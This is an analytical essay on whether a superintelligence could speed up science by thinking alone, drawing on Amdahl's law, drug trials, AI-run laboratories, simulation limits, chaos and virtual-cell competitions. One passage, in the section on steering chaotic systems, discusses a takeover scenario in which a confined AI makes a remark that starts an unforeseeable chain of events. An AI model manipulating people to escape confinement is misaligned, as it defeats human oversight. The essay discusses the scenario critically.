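Anissimov suggested speeding up experiments by making them smaller. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a researcher could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber. A fall of 56 metres takes about 3.4 seconds and a fall of one millimetre about a seventieth of a second, so the small version could run more than 200 times as often. This works because a short fall obeys the same law as a long one. Cells are already small, though, and a smaller dish does not make them divide sooner. Anissimov imagined networks of chemicals that imitate cell processes at higher speed, but somebody would have to check the imitation against real cells.

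Better sensors let a researcher learn from ten cells what once took a million, which saves material and leaves room for more experiments. Robots can run many of these experiments in parallel. Anissimov described a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and pictured warehouses running hundreds of millions of experiments together. Running experiments in parallel gives more results per year, but the first result doesn't arrive any sooner. A laboratory that gives a thousand drugs to a thousand groups of mice waits as long as one that gives a single drug to a single group.

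Choosing experiments well matters most for Kelly's argument, because it can reduce the number of rounds. Anissimov supposed that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. He had no evidence for that ratio in 2013, but researchers have since begun to measure how well AI systems choose experiments.

He cited the Second World War as a time when science sped up despite fixed natural processes, and thought innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. His list of wartime inventions is too generous, since Britain had working radar stations and a German jet had flown before the war began. The atomic bomb is a better example, because the Manhattan Project built two kinds in about three years, with enormous amounts of money and many of the best physicists alive.

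### The part of the work that thinking can speed up

Yudkowsky and Soares concede a good deal to Kelly in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, and illustrate this with a shopping trip. Someone buying groceries spends two hours travelling on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the trip takes 72 minutes instead of 180, which is 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times faster, because the hour in the shop remains.

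The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967, and engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. In the shopping trip *p* is two thirds and *s* is ten. However large *s* grows, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

Faster thinking saves little time when experiments are long. Suppose a study of whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice takes two months to plan, three years to run and one month to analyse. A mind that planned and analysed instantly would finish in 36 months rather than 39, about 8 per cent sooner. In software, where a test may take seconds, the same mind could work hundreds of times faster than a person.

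Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a good thinker also works on the slow part. They suggest that such a thinker could:

- realise that earlier observations already contain the answer;
- find a quicker test that is just as reliable;
- replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run together;
- combine several tests in one and untangle the results afterwards;
- build tools that speed up testing, such as a single bacterium engineered to make every drug on a researcher's list;
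- build a device that works under each of the ten likeliest theories, and skip the test.

These ideas are sound, but each has a condition. Combining many unreliable tests, for example, works only if their errors are independent. If a quick test is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority verdict of 25 such tests with independent errors is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the quick test uses mice and the drug behaves differently in humans, all 25 will give the same wrong answer.

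Building for every theory works when the theories are few and known. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. But the test satellite that engineers launched in 1977 had a circuit that could apply Einstein's correction to its clock. They left the circuit off for about twenty days, found the clock running fast by almost the predicted amount, and switched the correction on. That cost very little because they had only two possibilities to provide for, whereas nobody could build a drug that works under every theory of ageing.

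Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the sequence of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. The example shows that able people do attack bottlenecks, though the project saved only two years in fifteen. It is also a favourable case, because machines can read millions of DNA fragments in almost any order. The 2003 sequence also left out about 8 per cent of the genome, which contained long repeats that the machines of the time could not sort out. Researchers completed the sequence in 2022.

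### Experiments that wait for one another

A project's serial depth is the number of experiments that must run one after another because each depends on the result of the one before. Two projects with the same number of experiments can have very different serial depths.

Suppose one of 1,024 bottles is contaminated, and a one-day test can detect the contamination even in a mixture of drops from many bottles. Each test can at best halve the possibilities, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so finding the bottle takes at least ten tests. A researcher can design all ten beforehand by labeling the bottles from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary. The first mixture contains a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give the digits of the contaminated bottle's label. All ten tests can run on the same day, so the serial depth is one.

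Now suppose that a disease has 1,024 possible explanations and that the right way to split the remaining ones depends on the previous test's result. The researcher still needs ten tests but has to run them one after another, which takes ten days at one test a day. A faster thinker would spend less time each evening planning the next test but would still need the ten days.

Money can buy back some of those days if the researcher knows which test would follow each possible result. On the first day they run the first test together with both candidates for the second test, and later ignore the one they did not need. The price rises steeply with the number of steps they cover in advance:

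| Steps covered each day | Tests per day | Days needed | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

The Manhattan Project saved time by building plants for several methods of enriching uranium at once, because its leaders did not know which would work.

Good judgement saves time with fewer tests than trying every possibility at once. Suppose a project needs ten tests, each taking a day and each depending on the result of the one before. A researcher can guess every result in advance and run the ten tests that would follow if all the guesses were right. The results are useful up to the first wrong guess, and the researcher starts again from there the next day. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin needs 5.5 days on average, while someone who is right nine times in ten needs 1.9. Neither runs more than ten tests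 a day. This is the clearest way intelligence can replace waiting, and the time saved depends on how predictable the results are.

Real research often does not allow such preparation. A chemist cannot make improved versions of a promising molecule before learning which molecule is promising, unless they make versions of every candidate. A breeder needs the parents before the offspring. Doctors test a new drug for safety on a few people before they give it to thousands. Results also surprise researchers, who cannot prepare the next experiment for a result they did not anticipate.

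It is a matter of judgement how much of biology has this form. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that most progress comes from a few discoveries, often new tools for measuring or altering living things, and that many of these do not depend on one another. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei estimates that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments must follow others and too much would have to work the first time. His examples show that scientists have missed chances, but he admits that his tenfold figure is a guess, and he has a commercial interest in optimism about AI. Still, even he agrees with the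 main point of Kelly's 2008 essay, that nothing like an instant transformation would follow.

### Ageing and drug trials

Many biological processes run at speeds that no thinker controls. *E. coli* divides about every twenty minutes at best, a human cell in a dish divides about once a day, and a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years. Human ageing is about the slowest process that medicine studies. Amodei estimates that experiments on cells take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and human experiments often take years, or decades if they track long-term health.

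Researchers shorten the wait by studying animals that die sooner. The roundworm *C. elegans* lives for two to three weeks, so a laboratory could complete about fifty worm studies one after another in the time one mouse study takes. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon's group reported that changing a single gene more than doubled the worms' lifespan. Researchers can also start treatment late in an animal's life. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that giving mice the drug rapamycin from 600 days old raised the age by which 90 per cent of them had died, by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. A laboratory that keeps old mice ready can skip most of the wait. A treatment that works in worms or mice still needs a test in humans.

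The most ambitious way to shorten an experiment is to use a surrogate measure, something quick to observe in place of the outcome people care about. For example, a blood test might show within months whether a drug slows ageing. Amodei guesses that ageing research may most need reliable measures like this, and adds that drugs must not be able to improve the measure without improving health.

A drug can improve a surrogate measure, such as heart rhythm, while increasing deaths. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Better reasoning about the existing data might have raised the suspicion that the drugs were harmful, but it took a trial that counted deaths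 to settle the question.

A surrogate for ageing faces the same difficulty. Researchers can partly validate one without waiting, by measuring it in blood stored decades ago from people whose dates of death are now known. This shows that the measure predicts death in people who took no drug, but not that a drug which lowers it also postpones death. Showing that for the first time would require a long trial or a very large one.

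Trials are slow for different reasons, and enrolling more people helps with only some of them. The US Food and Drug Administration gives typical lengths of several months for the first phase of human trials, up to two years for the second and one to four years for the third. Researchers spend part of that time waiting for enough patients to fall ill or die, and a larger trial shortens the wait. Suppose 2.5 per cent of untreated people in a trial die each year and a drug cuts this to 2 per cent. The researchers need about 840 deaths to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which takes roughly 37,500 person-years of follow-up. They could follow 3,750 people for ten years or 37,500 people for one.

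A trial of a more effective drug needs far fewer people. If the drug halved the death rate, about 90 deaths would be enough to detect the effect. Amodei similarly attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work. An AI that invented stronger drugs would therefore speed up trials too, even if regulations and biology stayed the same.

The Covid-19 vaccine trials show which delays remain after that. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and waited until 170 of them had caught the disease, 8 in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group. Twice as many volunteers would have produced those cases in about half the time. But each volunteer received two doses three weeks apart, and the regulator wanted a median of two months' observation after the second dose, in case side effects appeared late. More volunteers would not have shortened either step. Regulators authorised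 the first Covid-19 vaccines about nine months after human testing began. Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough, but that would have meant giving up most of the observation period.

In the imagined trial of an ageing drug, too, a one-year study of 37,500 people is an adequate substitute for a longer one only if the drug works within the year. If it slows damage that builds up over decades, death rates will hardly differ in the first year however many people take part. It would take fifty years to find out directly whether a pill taken at forty adds healthy years at ninety. People might accept indirect evidence much earlier, and they could start taking the drug while the long study ran.

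### Do AI systems choose better experiments?

The fourth of Anissimov's ways can now be tested. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, had a robot mix red, yellow and blue dyes with water until the mixture absorbed light like a target sample. In some runs, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures. In others, the choice was made by Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks a promising next trial. Claude was not told that the task involved colour. It matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for two of them and failed to match the third in 48.

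Saving 11 mixtures on each of two targets is evidence that better choices reduce serial depth, since every mixture depended on the previous results. But the evidence is thin, because the team ran each method only once per target and the standard method chose its first 12 mixtures at random. At about five minutes per mixture, the saving was less than an hour per target.

*Evidence-Grounded Agentic Formulation Development in an Autonomous Laboratory* (Bannigan, 2026) compares three ways to find mixtures that help the body absorb paclitaxel, a cancer drug that dissolves poorly. With equal budgets, 50 per cent of the mixtures that an AI agent chose performed well, against 17 per cent for an older statistical system and 2 per cent for a plan that researchers fixed in advance. The agent found 12 mixtures that met all four of the project's goals, and the older system found 6, but the best absorption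 that each achieved was about the same.

AI systems do less well on harder tests. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) turned six published studies into tests in which an AI agent orders experiments in three or four batches. The agent receives the results that the original laboratory recorded or, for one study, a computer model's estimates. The subjects include gene-cutting enzymes, catalysts and magnetic alloys, and the agent can test at most 11 per cent of the candidates. To pass, it must find enough good candidates and produce a model that ranks untested ones well. Ten AI systems together passed 51 of 180 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 72 per cent of its attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67 per cent.

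Early choices decided one of these contests, a search for variants of a biological sensor. Successful agents found good variants in 70 per cent of their first orders. The others reached that rate only in the last of three rounds, too late to collect enough good ones. Some agents may also have remembered the published results, which would inflate their scores. For each contest, Wen and Liu had written a fairly simple program that passed, so the strongest agents were still unreliable at tasks that ordinary methods could do.

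These contests ask for the best item from a list. Discovering a law is closer to what Kelly meant by science, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, tried to test whether AI can do that. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026) describes an AI system called Albert that explores five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world follows about five rules unlike those on Earth. Albert has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. It proposes hypotheses, picks an experiment, runs it and repeats until it is ready to submit a theory.

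With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its language model, Albert found all five chemical rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two chemical ones. In each of ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and stronger models have appeared since, so the June figures understate what AI can do now.

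The agency kept only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise false rules. That scoring is generous, because in a real laboratory a false rule leads to more experiments before anyone discards it. Still, the result counts against the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read, since nobody had written these rules down. It also supports Kelly's argument, because Albert found the rules by experimenting.

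### Laboratories run by AI

The largest published demonstration with real materials connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues tried to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. In this method, researchers mix molecular machinery from broken-open bacteria with DNA, salts and sources of energy. The best recipe depends on dozens of ingredients that affect one another.

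GPT-5 designed plates holding hundreds of tiny reactions, software checked that the robots could run them, and the laboratory sent back the results for the next round. In six rounds over six months, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, against $698 in the best earlier work, and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre.

Ginkgo's staff did part of this work. They wrote the robots' instructions, loaded the materials, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed, and improved the DNA and the bacterial soup between rounds. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the earlier record-holders' paper, along with the better DNA and soup. This design cannot show how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices. The team also did not compare GPT-5 with a human group or a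 standard optimiser on the same budget. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and that people had to oversee the work.

Most reactions incubated for 20 hours, and plates within a round can incubate side by side, so six rounds need about five days of incubation. Less than 3 per cent of the project's roughly 180 days was therefore unavoidable waiting. Preparation, queues for machines, repairs to the process and human work took up the rest. By Amdahl's law, a better-organised laboratory could have gone many times faster, and the last three rounds took only two months. Kelly's objection that cells are slow is weak for this kind of problem.

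People still play a large part in other such laboratories. In those that *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) covers, people set the goal and the tools, and experts have to judge whether a procedure makes scientific sense. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) reports that a robot called Eve at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden can now propose, run and interpret experiments on yeast with little human help. Google is developing a prototype that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*, an article for *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) reports that in a search involving the muscle protein myoglobin, the system mistook a molecule for an improvement until a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. Thinking alone had not revealed the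 error, which used up a round of experiments, but the system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

Checking can also become the slowest step. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can verify a candidate answer almost for free, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, whose robots make and test new materials day and night, about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams overnight, the system messages a graduate student. In 2023 the laboratory's scientists reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers doubted that the materials were new and that the data supported the claims,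 and the journal published a correction about two years later.

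## Can computer simulation replace physical experiments?

A simulation can replace experiments on a process if people know the rules the process follows, a computer can work through them in a reasonable time, and small errors do not grow too fast. Anissimov expected faster minds to make more and more processes meet these conditions. In *Think Twice* he argued that once a process can be simulated with a reasonable amount of computing power, a superintelligence could run it tens of millions of times faster than it happens in nature. Kelly had already objected on The Technium that checking such a model takes as long as the real process does.

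Anissimov also thought that physical experiments must confirm a model, so the two writers disagree less than they seem to. In his view, though, people need to confirm each part of it only once and can then rely on it, as engineers calculate the strength of a new bridge without building a trial one. Aircraft design falls somewhere between the two positions. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner around 1980, but still needed to test 11 for the 787 a quarter of a century later, when better computer simulation of airflow had replaced most of the experiments.

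### When nobody knows the rules

A simulation works out the consequences of rules that people wrote into it or that it learned from data. If a drug blocks a protein that biologists have never linked to the drug, a simulated cell that lacks this interaction will run without errors and give the wrong answer.

Kelly had written that people would simulate a cell "someday", and a group led by Markus Covert at Stanford University did so four years later. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, and used more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the living bacterium needs. The group then compared the growth of simulated and real mutants, each with one gene disabled. Where the two disagreed, the researchers could trace the error to particular enzymes whose published speeds were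 probably wrong. They then measured those enzymes in the laboratory, and the simulation saved them work by showing which ones to measure.

### When the calculation is too long

Physicists know the equations that govern ordinary matter, but cannot solve them exactly for more than a few dozen interacting particles. In quantum mechanics, a group of particles that each have two possible states, such as electrons whose spin points up or down, can be in a blend of every combination of states at once. An exact description needs a number for each combination. Ten particles have 1,024 combinations. Fifty have about 10¹⁵, and storing that many numbers takes about 18 million gigabytes, roughly the memory of the largest supercomputers. With 300 particles there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe, so no intelligence could write the list down. If someone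 built a good enough quantum computer, it could represent the 300 particles with 300 quantum bits.

Chemists avoid the quantum description by treating atoms as small balls that push and pull on each other according to Newton's laws, a method called molecular dynamics. Atoms in a molecule vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so the simulation has to advance in steps of about two femtoseconds. Simulating a millisecond of motion takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps. A machine that computes a million steps a second, about the pace of the fastest ones built for this work, needs almost six days. The simulation runs 500 million times slower than the molecule, whereas Anissimov imagined one running tens of millions of times faster.

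More hardware helps a chemist simulate a bigger molecule but does much less for a longer stretch of time, because the steps must run in order, each starting from the positions the previous one produced. An *E. coli* cell contains about 10¹¹ atoms, and following one twenty-minute division atom by atom would take 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 19,000 years at a million steps a second. A computer that ran a million times faster would still need a week. Light would travel only 0.3 millimetres during each of its steps, which would make it hard for distant parts of the machine to exchange results.

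Anissimov understated what computers could do when he wrote in 2013 that they could simulate a few hundred atoms for a few microseconds. Three years earlier, D. E. Shaw Research in New York had simulated a small protein in water, about 18,000 atoms, for a full millisecond. But he did not expect even a superintelligence to simulate everything in such detail. He thought it would run detailed simulations for a while, draw "several thousand generalities" from them, and use those instead.

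### Why some shortcuts work

Scientists have always used simplified models, which work very well when large-scale behaviour depends on a few averages. They can calculate the pressure in a tyre from the temperature, the volume and the amount of air, because the differences between individual molecules cancel out. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks several kilometres wide and calculate ten days of weather in an hour or two. A forecast for tomorrow is good enough for a farmer, even though, as an essayist on Edge argued, any model smaller than the world itself is inaccurate and its errors grow.

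Shortcuts in simulation fail when they leave out details that decide the outcome. Instead of tracking every combination of electron positions, chemists often calculate only the average density of electrons at each point in space. That works for most molecules and metals, where each electron responds mainly to the average of the others. In cobalt oxide, the electrons avoid one another individually, and the simpler versions of the method wrongly predict that it conducts electricity like a metal. Small details often decide outcomes in living things too. A change to a single letter of DNA causes sickle-cell disease, and a model that averaged over the letters would miss it.

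A modeller can check whether a shortcut leaves out something important by comparing it with the full calculation. When the full calculation would take too long, only an experiment can check the shortcut. This is the best argument for Kelly's position, and it gets weaker as computers improve.

### When small errors grow

Even with the right rules and a fast computer, some systems resist prediction because tiny errors grow exponentially. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic. If the error starts at δ₀ and grows as δ₀e^(λt), it reaches a size Δ that ruins the forecast after a time

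*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast length depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so better measurement extends it only a little. If λ is 1 per second, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by ln(10⁶) ≈ 14 seconds, and a billionfold improvement extends it by about 21 seconds.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this to question the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited abilities. It gives the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days do worse than guessing from the historical record for that place and season.

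*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a simpler case, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps *L* between them are at least 5 cm. If the ball hits a disc slightly away from the expected point, the curved surface sends it off at a slightly different angle, and the error widens on the way to the next disc. The error grows by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, or 5, at each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has become 2.4 cm, and nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc.

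AI Impacts, the research group that published the calculation, said quantum mechanics prevents any intelligence from predicting more than 12 bounces, but this limit is too strict. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object's position and speed can both be fixed, but it allows more precision for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, it allows errors in position about ten million times smaller than an atom. With errors that small, the same formula gives about 22 bounces.

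| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | about 3 |
| A ten-thousandth of a millimetre | about 8 |
| The width of an atom | about 12 |
| The limit set by quantum mechanics | about 22 |

The correction helps Heninger's general point, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

Chaos is a smaller obstacle to replacing experiments than it may appear, because researchers usually want to know how often balls of a given kind escape, or how many patients out of a thousand a drug will help, rather than where one particular ball will go. Heninger and Johnson accept that a chaotic system's statistics are often predictable even when its path is not. They add that this fails for systems whose statistics themselves drift unpredictably, or that can settle into several different patterns depending on how they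 start.

Kelly's essay on thinkism does not mention chaos, but years earlier, in his book *Out of Control*, he had complained that people misunderstood chaos theory as proof that nobody can predict complex systems. He quoted the physicist Doyne Farmer, who compared chaos to a hit record. On the hit side, order becomes unpredictable, while on the other side, things that look disordered turn out to be predictable for a short time.

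### Steering what nobody can predict

Heninger then argued that chaos limits skill, because a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Readers of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong disputed this inference. Heninger himself had noted that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and repeatedly sending it up the same safe ramp. One reader quoted the writer Gwern, who said that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

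The mathematics supports the readers. Suppose a player can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the player measures again and corrects it. Errors never build up, so the same modest precision is enough for 12 bounces or 12,000. Engineers control the hot, unstable gas in experimental fusion reactors the same way, adjusting magnets thousands of times a second. Kapitza's pendulum, another of the readers' examples, needs no measurement because the very fast vibration of its pivot keeps it upside down.

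A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", since a weak push at the right moment can have a large effect. Others replied that the steering has to continue, because a chaotic system left alone soon stops behaving as intended, and that other people can cancel a small push if they watch the system more closely. Both points seem right, and together they count against a kind of story about superintelligence described in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). In this story, a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, which leads to a series of events that no human could have foreseen. If the AI could not keep correcting the course of events, it would have to predict each step in advance.

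*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a post by another critic, points out that if chaos prevented successful planning, humans could not have planned anything either. Nobody has measured how much predictable structure remains to be found, but the critic sees no reason to think that little is left.

These replies support the idea that a superintelligence could be far more skilful than people in a chaotic world, but not the idea that it could succeed by thinking alone. The pinball player needs flippers, and the fusion engineers need sensors and magnets that work continuously.

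### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, the most successful computer model in biology, predicts a protein's finished shape directly from its sequence of amino acids. It does not simulate the movement of atoms as the protein folds, which would take the hundreds of billions of steps described above. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of most atoms.

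AlphaFold learned to do this from about 170,000 structures that researchers had determined by experiment, mostly by crystallising a protein and firing X-rays at it. Laboratories had been depositing them in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, when it held seven. At the data bank's usual estimate of about $100,000 per structure, they represent some $17 billion of laboratory work. AlphaFold also used huge collections of protein sequences from living things, in which evolution had in effect tested which combinations of amino acids work. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one is often harmful unless the other changes too, so the two tend to vary together across species.

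By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for each structure in the training set. This is good evidence for Anissimov's view that people can verify a pattern in some cases and then use it in many more. But the predictions are less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and AlphaFold 2 was not built to show how a single mutation changes a protein's shape or how a protein moves. Kelly had mocked a story in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours. AI did solve most of the problem, but it learned from half a century of measurements.

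Models of DNA depend on measurement in the same way. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues) describes a Google DeepMind system that takes a stretch of DNA a million letters long and predicts how changing one letter affects nearby genes in a particular type of cell. Most existing surveys of cells cover too few people to reveal such effects directly. When set so that 90 per cent of its positive answers are right, the system finds twice as many of the letter changes known to alter gene activity as earlier models did. The team has scored 7 million common variants, far more than anyone could test one by one. But the system learned from surveys of human and mouse cells across the whole body, and to handle a new type of cell it needs a measurement of which genes are active there.

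### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992. The directors of its weapons laboratories still report every year on whether the warheads would work, and they rely heavily on simulations in place of test explosions.

Physicists had 1,054 earlier nuclear tests to learn from. They adjusted their programs until these reproduced the recorded results, and they use them mainly to check whether ageing or a replacement part would take a weapon outside the range that the tests covered. They also still run experiments, using chemical explosives to compress plutonium in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. To learn how plutonium ages, they mixed in a form of it that decays faster, so the metal accumulated decades of damage in a few years. This sped up a slow natural process, though it worked because radioactive decay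 drives the damage.

The same community had less success predicting something it had never seen. Scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California fire lasers at a pellet of hydrogen to make its atoms fuse. For a campaign that ended in 2012, their simulations indicated that the pellet would release more energy than the lasers delivered, but the results fell far short. The facility first produced that result in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments. The physicists had excellent computers and understood the basic equations, but their programs had left out or misjudged important details, including small flaws in the pellets.

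### Robots trained in simulation

Robotics comes closest to what Anissimov described, because robots obey Newton's laws, his example of rules that a fast mind could put into a computer. In 2018 OpenAI trained software to turn a cube in the fingers of a robot hand. The software practised entirely in simulation and gathered about a hundred years of experience in 50 hours, mostly by running thousands of simulated hands at once.

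The laws of motion do not specify how slippery a particular fingertip is or how long a motor takes to respond. So when OpenAI's researchers trained software to control a robot hand, they varied the friction, weights and sizes from one simulated hand to the next, and the software had to learn movements that worked across the whole range. They hoped the real hand would fall within that range, and it did. In 2019 the hand solved a Rubik's cube, although it solved the hardest scrambles only one time in five.

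This method works when the unknown is a number and people can guess its range. It would not help with an unknown mechanism, because people can't vary something they don't know to include in the model. In the drug example, researchers could simulate cells with any number of different settings, but none of the cells would contain the missing connection.

Some teams also correct the simulator with measurements. Researchers at the University of Zurich adjusted a simulator with recordings from a few real flights, then used it to train a racing drone. The drone got the equivalent of 23 days of flying in less than an hour. In 2023 they reported that it had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots.

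### Virtual cells

Biologists hope a "virtual cell" could predict how a living cell responds to a drug or a genetic change, and so replace many laboratory tests. The standard task is to predict how turning down one gene changes the activity of all the others. Nobody knows enough rules to calculate this, so the models have to learn from data on cells in which researchers have already made such changes.

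A simple baseline in these tests involves almost no reasoning. *Systema*, a 2025 comparison, averaged all the altered cells in the training data and used the result as the prediction for every new gene. For a pair of genes, it averaged the known effects of each. Across ten datasets, these averages did about as well as three leading methods. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven AI models, including five foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks). None did better than the simple baselines. At Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method beat the best AI models.

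*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that foundation models do better on some measures in newer comparisons, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, has tested the question in a public competition. For 2025 it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after turning down 300 genes, gave competitors part of the data, and asked them to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models did not yet beat naive baselines consistently, and almost all were worse than a baseline at predicting the activity level of each gene. They improved at recognising which genes respond and at telling one disturbance from another, but competitors found that they could raise their score for telling disturbances apart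 by exaggerating every predicted change.

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task that comes closer to replacing an experiment. Competitors received data on undisturbed cells of six types and had to predict what turning down particular genes would do to them. The institute ran these experiments itself and kept all the results for the six types secret. It chose this design because many important cells, such as rare ones or those that do not grow outside the body, are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly.

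DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reported the results of the Arc virtual cell competition in November. At least the first six teams looked up what happened when researchers turned down the same gene in other cells, then adjusted those results for the new cell. They could do this because 298 of the 300 test genes already had results in two common laboratory cell types. The third-placed company, Xaira Therapeutics, had trained a foundation model on more than 37 million cells, but still combined its output with measured results and corrected it statistically.

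The gene-sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, against 0.33 for the runner-up. In the title of its announcement, Illumina (2026) credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of measurements on more than 200 cell types. The runner-up was a team of two independent researchers with no laboratory or pre-trained model, who cleaned and combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies and finished ahead of companies with private data. Careful thinking about existing measurements was therefore enough for second place, but the entry with a large new set of measurements had a clear lead. One competition cannot show how much of that lead came from Illumina's data and how much from its methods.

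The organisers' own analysis found that the models overestimated how similarly different types of cell respond when the same gene is turned down. The real responses had an average similarity of 0.55, while the leading models predicted between 0.77 and 0.89. The models applied what cells have in common without learning what makes each type different. They also predicted too many effects. Turning down a gene typically altered the activity of 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500 in the practice round. All the models did worse on a brain-cancer cell line in which the typical change altered 102 genes. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that the models did not yet add much to looking up the measurement from another cell line.

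A better reasoner might extract more from the same data, as the two independent researchers did, but much of the field's money is going towards new measurements. Biohub, the research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, and its partners announced a commitment of $1.8 billion in funding, data, computing and new measuring technology in *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026). Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and Meta are contributing $300 million of that to produce the technologies and datasets that predictive models need.

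## Where has AI advanced by thinking alone, and where has it still needed experiments?

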